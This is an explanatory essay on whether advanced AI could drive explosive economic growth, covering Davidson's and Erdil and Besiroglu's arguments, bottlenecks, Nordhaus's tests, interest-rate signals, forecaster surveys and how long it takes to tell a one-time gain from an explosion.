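Davidson's 2021 Open Philanthropy report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as a rise of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of all countries. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, require output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes recoveries from disasters. If output fell from 100 to 70 and then rebounded to 95, it would have grown 36% but would still be below its old peak. The economist William Nordhaus sets a lower threshold of 20% a year.

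At a growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 10 years | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 231 years | 1.03 times | World output around 1400 |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | Output per person in the leading economies since 1900 |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times | World output shortly after 1900 |
| 9.5% | 7.6 years | 2.5 times | China's average, 1979 to 2018 |
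| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times | Nordhaus's threshold |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times | Davidson's threshold |

A worldwide threshold can miss explosive growth in a few countries. If a quarter of the world economy grew by 30% a year and the rest by 3%, world growth would start at just under 10% and take about seven years to pass 20%. National figures would show the change much sooner.

### Why growth might accelerate again

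Davidson starts with the history of world growth, which rose from 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE to 0.3% by 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. He attributes the rise to a loop in which ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Doubling the number of workers and factories can double output even without new ideas, because any number of factories can use the same idea. If the stock of ideas doubles too, output more than doubles.

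The feedback loop between economic growth and population growth ended around 1880, when people in developed countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI systems that could do any job would restore the loop, because a richer economy could build more of these systems to work in it.

The historical record is weaker evidence than those tenfold steps suggest. Models fitted to it typically imply that the world economy should already be growing about 7% a year, twice the actual rate. When Davidson corrected for this, it delayed the predicted explosion by about 40 years. He also accepts that the evidence for his explanation would be undermined if growth did not accelerate between 5000 BCE and 1500, which is possible because the ancient data are so uncertain.

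Erdil and Besiroglu derive a condition much like the one for self-sustaining AI research. Growth accelerates if the sum of the returns to research effort and β exceeds 1, where β measures how strongly output responds to capital, including AI workers. They take a value of 0.32 for the returns to research effort from US data, so β has to exceed 0.68. Ordinary capital contributes about 0.3 to β. If AI could replace half of labour's contribution, β would rise to 0.65 and the sum to 0.97, just short of the condition. Replacing all of labour's contribution would bring β close to 1.

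Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument is that cheap digital workers could produce explosive growth without any new ideas. They estimate that hardware matching one human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested 20% of its output could add AI workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. A higher estimate of the brain's computing power raises the cost to $150,000, and they agree that explosive growth then looks unlikely at current prices. But if hardware prices keep halving every two and a half years, the cost would fall to $15,000 in about eight years.

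The $15,000 doesn't include a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots at around $100,000 each. If every digital worker needed one, the economy would have to save 83% of its output by the same formula. Desk work needs no robots, so the argument for explosive growth is much stronger for an economy of office jobs than for one that also includes building houses and caring for patients.

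Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. Davidson gives more than 10% in his main text and about 30% in an appendix. Economists in a survey he cites were far more sceptical, and all of them thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But that question is a poor test of a late explosion, because 75 years of 2% growth followed by five years of 30% growth would average only 3.6%.

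### Bottlenecks, regulation and slow adoption

Economists who doubt explosive growth often point to bottlenecks, in this case tasks that AI can't do. Davidson thinks bottlenecks could explain why a century of automation has not raised growth. Farming, for example, became enormously more productive, but once people were buying all the food they wanted, the rest of the economy determined the growth rate.

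Erdil and Besiroglu reply that even a bottlenecked economy could become much larger. They apply the bottleneck formula, with some substitution between tasks, to the whole economy. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks at almost no cost and people move to the remaining 10%. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. With no substitution, output still rises tenfold.

These numbers assume unlimited AI labour. At an elasticity of 0.87, the highest value Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible, the same formula multiplies output by about 49 million, which shows that the assumption no longer holds. They acknowledge that if AI supplied only nine times the human input on every task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers.

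Erdil and Besiroglu would be less confident if tasks were much harder to substitute for one another, with an elasticity below about a third. The share of tasks left to people matters at least as much. If AI could do only half of all tasks, an elasticity of 0.5 would give a fourfold rise in output, which is explosive if it takes five years but not ten. Davidson thinks it less than 50% likely that some bottleneck would keep growth below 30%, but says he spent very little time on the question. The case for bottlenecks would be weaker if firms reorganised work so that tasks once thought essential no longer held up production.

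Governments could also create bottlenecks on purpose, for instance by requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the money and military power at stake would tempt countries to break any agreement. They cite England, which banned the export of key industrial machines and the emigration of skilled workers, and failed to stop either. But England was trying to keep a technology to itself while using it freely at home, so the example is weak evidence about countries that restrict their own use. Erdil and Besiroglu find a lasting slowdown more plausible if large and visible AI failures frighten governments into action.

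The third doubt is about speed. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, however, probably fewer than 10% of people use it. Using a chatbot is also very different from handing a whole job over to AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

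Sarma and colleagues list observations that should make people with long timelines reconsider, including AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August 2026, according to the company's own index, though "leading" work under supervision is a looser standard than automating it.

### Nordhaus's tests

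In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in US data. He revised the paper in 2017 and published it in an economics journal in 2021.

In his model, firms produce output from labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves quickly. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and the improvement eventually stops mattering. If it is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production. The economy then consists mostly of machines that produce better machines, and growth keeps rising. With an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth takes off after about 70 years. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes.

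| Variable | If an explosion is coming | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | About 1, so the result is ambiguous |
| Total factor productivity | Grows faster and faster | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls faster and faster | Fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–12 |
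| Capital stock relative to output | Rises faster and faster | Fell slightly in every period since 1960 |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Software rose from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012, but computers' share fell |
| Real wages | Grow faster and faster | Growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–13 |
| Spending on goods that are getting cheaper | Takes a rising share of budgets | The share fell slightly |

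Only the income and capital shares moved toward explosive growth, and both moved slowly. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. If the trend since 2000 continued, that would happen around 2100.

Nordhaus also checked whether measurement error was hiding faster growth. If firms were getting more from information technology than the statistics recorded, productivity should have jumped in the industries that use it, and it had not. For consumer goods, he considered an extreme case in which statisticians missed improvements of 10% a year in products worth 2.5% of the economy. He calculated that this would understate total productivity growth by 0.025 percentage points a year, but the correct figure is 0.25 points (10% of 2.5%). That is a quarter of measured productivity growth, though still far too little to hide explosive growth.

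His data end between 2012 and 2015, before generative AI, so the tests don't measure AI's effect on the economy. Repeating them would be easy because US agencies publish the figures. If the old trend had continued, capital's share would be about 45% in 2026, up from about 40% in 2015. A share well above 45% would suggest that the process has sped up, and a share still near 40% would weaken one of the only two positive results.

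### Signs that should come early and late

A test can refute the claim that an explosion is imminent only if the variable it tracks must change before growth does. In Nordhaus's model, the shares of capital and of information capital must both change first. Because these shares are ratios of dollar values, mistakes in measuring quality barely affect them. Productivity, wages and output change late, and productivity can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Prices of capital goods can mislead in the short run. When demand for AI outruns the supply of chips, as rising rents suggested it did in spring 2026, capital becomes more expensive at the very time it should become cheaper under Nordhaus's test.

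A rise in capital's share of income might give only a short warning of explosive growth. In a model of this kind, the ratio of capital's income to labour's grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the gap between the growth rates of effective capital and labour. With an elasticity σ of 1.25 and a gap of 15% a year, capital's share takes about 60 years to rise from 40% to 80%. With an elasticity of 2 and a gap of 50%, it takes about seven. AI that could replace workers outright would raise both the elasticity and the gap, so capital's share could rise quickly even if it has risen slowly in the past.

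Nordhaus's results lowered Davidson's probability of explosive growth before 2040 but hardly changed it for the second half of the century. He expects data on the economic value of machine learning to give more warning than national statistics. For example, if a sector worth 0.1% of world output doubles every year, it adds 0.1 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 1.6 in the fifth and almost 13 in the eighth. Most fast-growing sectors slow down long before then, so early growth in the AI industry is necessary for explosive growth but is weak evidence that it will follow.

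### The test from interest rates

Interest rates could react earlier still, because they depend on what people expect. Someone who expects to be far richer in 20 years has less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Both push up the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. A standard formula is

r = δ + θg,

where δ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If δ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. No rich country's government pays anything close to 31% above inflation, so investors clearly don't regard an explosion as certain and imminent.

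Moderate rates rule out much less than that. Suppose investors expect 2% growth for ten years and see a 20% chance that it then jumps to 30% for another ten. On the same assumptions, the real rate on a 20-year bond rises from 3% to only about 4%. Even a 50% chance raises it to only about 6%. The effect is small because a bond is most valuable in the futures where its owner stays relatively poor, and those futures keep its price up. Government borrowing could also raise the rate by one point.

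The direction of the effect is also open to dispute. Erdil and Besiroglu note that people might save less if they expect to be richer, which would raise interest rates, but that AI might also concentrate income among people who save a lot, which would lower them. Fear of a catastrophe would raise rates just as hope of a boom does, because both give people less reason to save. The test also measures only investors' beliefs, which may be wrong. A large rise in long-term real rates that government debt couldn't explain would be worth taking seriously, but low rates show only that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth soon.

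### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

The August 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute linked faster AI progress to wider change. The two organizations asked 8 AI forecasting specialists and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on general questions, whether the pace of AI progress would triple before 2029.

One test measures progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The acceleration counts as threefold if effective compute grows as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

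Suppose it grew tenfold a year in those six years, with computing power contributing a factor of 4 and algorithms a factor of 2.5. The total gain would be a millionfold. To repeat that gain in two years while computing power still grew fourfold a year, algorithms would have to improve 250-fold a year, six times their old pace on a logarithmic scale. The forecasters thought a large acceleration in computing power was unlikely, so nearly all the speed-up would have to come from software.

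| Forecast of a threefold acceleration | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition more than doubled the superforecasters' median estimate and barely moved the specialists', so it removed most of the disagreement. Success on day-long research tasks would have given both groups little new information, because many of them already expected it by 2027. Month-long projects are therefore more useful to test. The unguided agents whose papers the original authors rejected were attempting roughly this kind of work, though they had only six days for each question.

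The two groups disagreed far more about how an acceleration would affect the world. METR and the institute needed outcomes that anyone could recognise, so they asked about four extreme ones, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The specialists' median forecast was above 18% for each outcome, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Most specialists thought such an acceleration implied AI as capable as people in general, but many superforecasters did not.

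Energy use is a good indicator because it is physical and hard to dispute, but this test is very hard to meet. If energy use grew in line with an economy expanding by 30% a year, it would take 2.6 years to double. The world could therefore meet Davidson's definition for years without meeting this one. The medians are also fragile because there were 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

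### Why research gains show up late

AI could double research output without visibly affecting growth for a decade. National accounts value most research at cost, so if the same budget produces twice as many findings, measured research doesn't change. The gain appears only when firms turn the findings into products or cheaper methods. Davidson cites work by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggesting that this can take decades.

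Suppose new knowledge raises productivity by 1% a year, and AI permanently doubles its flow. Suppose the extra findings start to affect production after 5 years, and their effect on growth rises steadily to its full size at 25 years. Ten years after the doubling, productivity growth is 1.25% and output is only about 0.6% higher than it would otherwise have been. After 25 years, growth is 2% and output is about 10% higher. If ideas also become harder to find, the gain is smaller.

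Research output can therefore rise sharply while the national accounts stay flat, so the accounts can't refute a recent claim about research. The same example shows that even a real doubling of research can fall far short of explosive growth. Anthropic's corrected estimate of AI's direct effect on US productivity, at most 0.8 points a year, would also raise growth of 2% only to 2.8%.

### How long it takes to tell a jump from an explosion

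A one-time gain can look like the start of an explosion because new technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Growth accelerates while they are spreading faster each year. The table compares two invented economies that would grow by 2% a year without AI. In one, AI raises output by 50% in total as firms adopt it. In the other, AI's contribution to growth doubles every three years.

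| Year | Growth with a one-time gain of 50% | Growth on the way to an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 6 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 9 | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| 12 | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| 15 | 4.2% | 7.9% |
| 18 | 4.3% | 13.8% |
| 21 | 3.9% | 25.5% |

If growth also varies from year to year by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, an analyst needs about 15 years of data to tell the two curves apart reliably. Growth on the explosive curve passes 30% in year 22, so the analyst would have about seven years' notice. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the analyst already knows the shapes of both curves.

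Growth could also pass the 30% threshold without staying that high. Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument for explosive growth is that a one-time gain could be large and fast enough to qualify. If output rose 100-fold at a constant rate over 17 years, it would grow by more than 30% each year, and growth could then return to 2%. Even a single doubling would qualify if it took two and a half years or less.

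Adoption data could distinguish the two cases sooner than growth data alone. If each firm gains about the same amount from AI, a one-time gain adds most to growth when about half of the eventual users have adopted AI, around year 17 in the table. If most firms already used AI as fully as they could and growth still sped up every year, a single gain spreading through the economy could not explain the acceleration.
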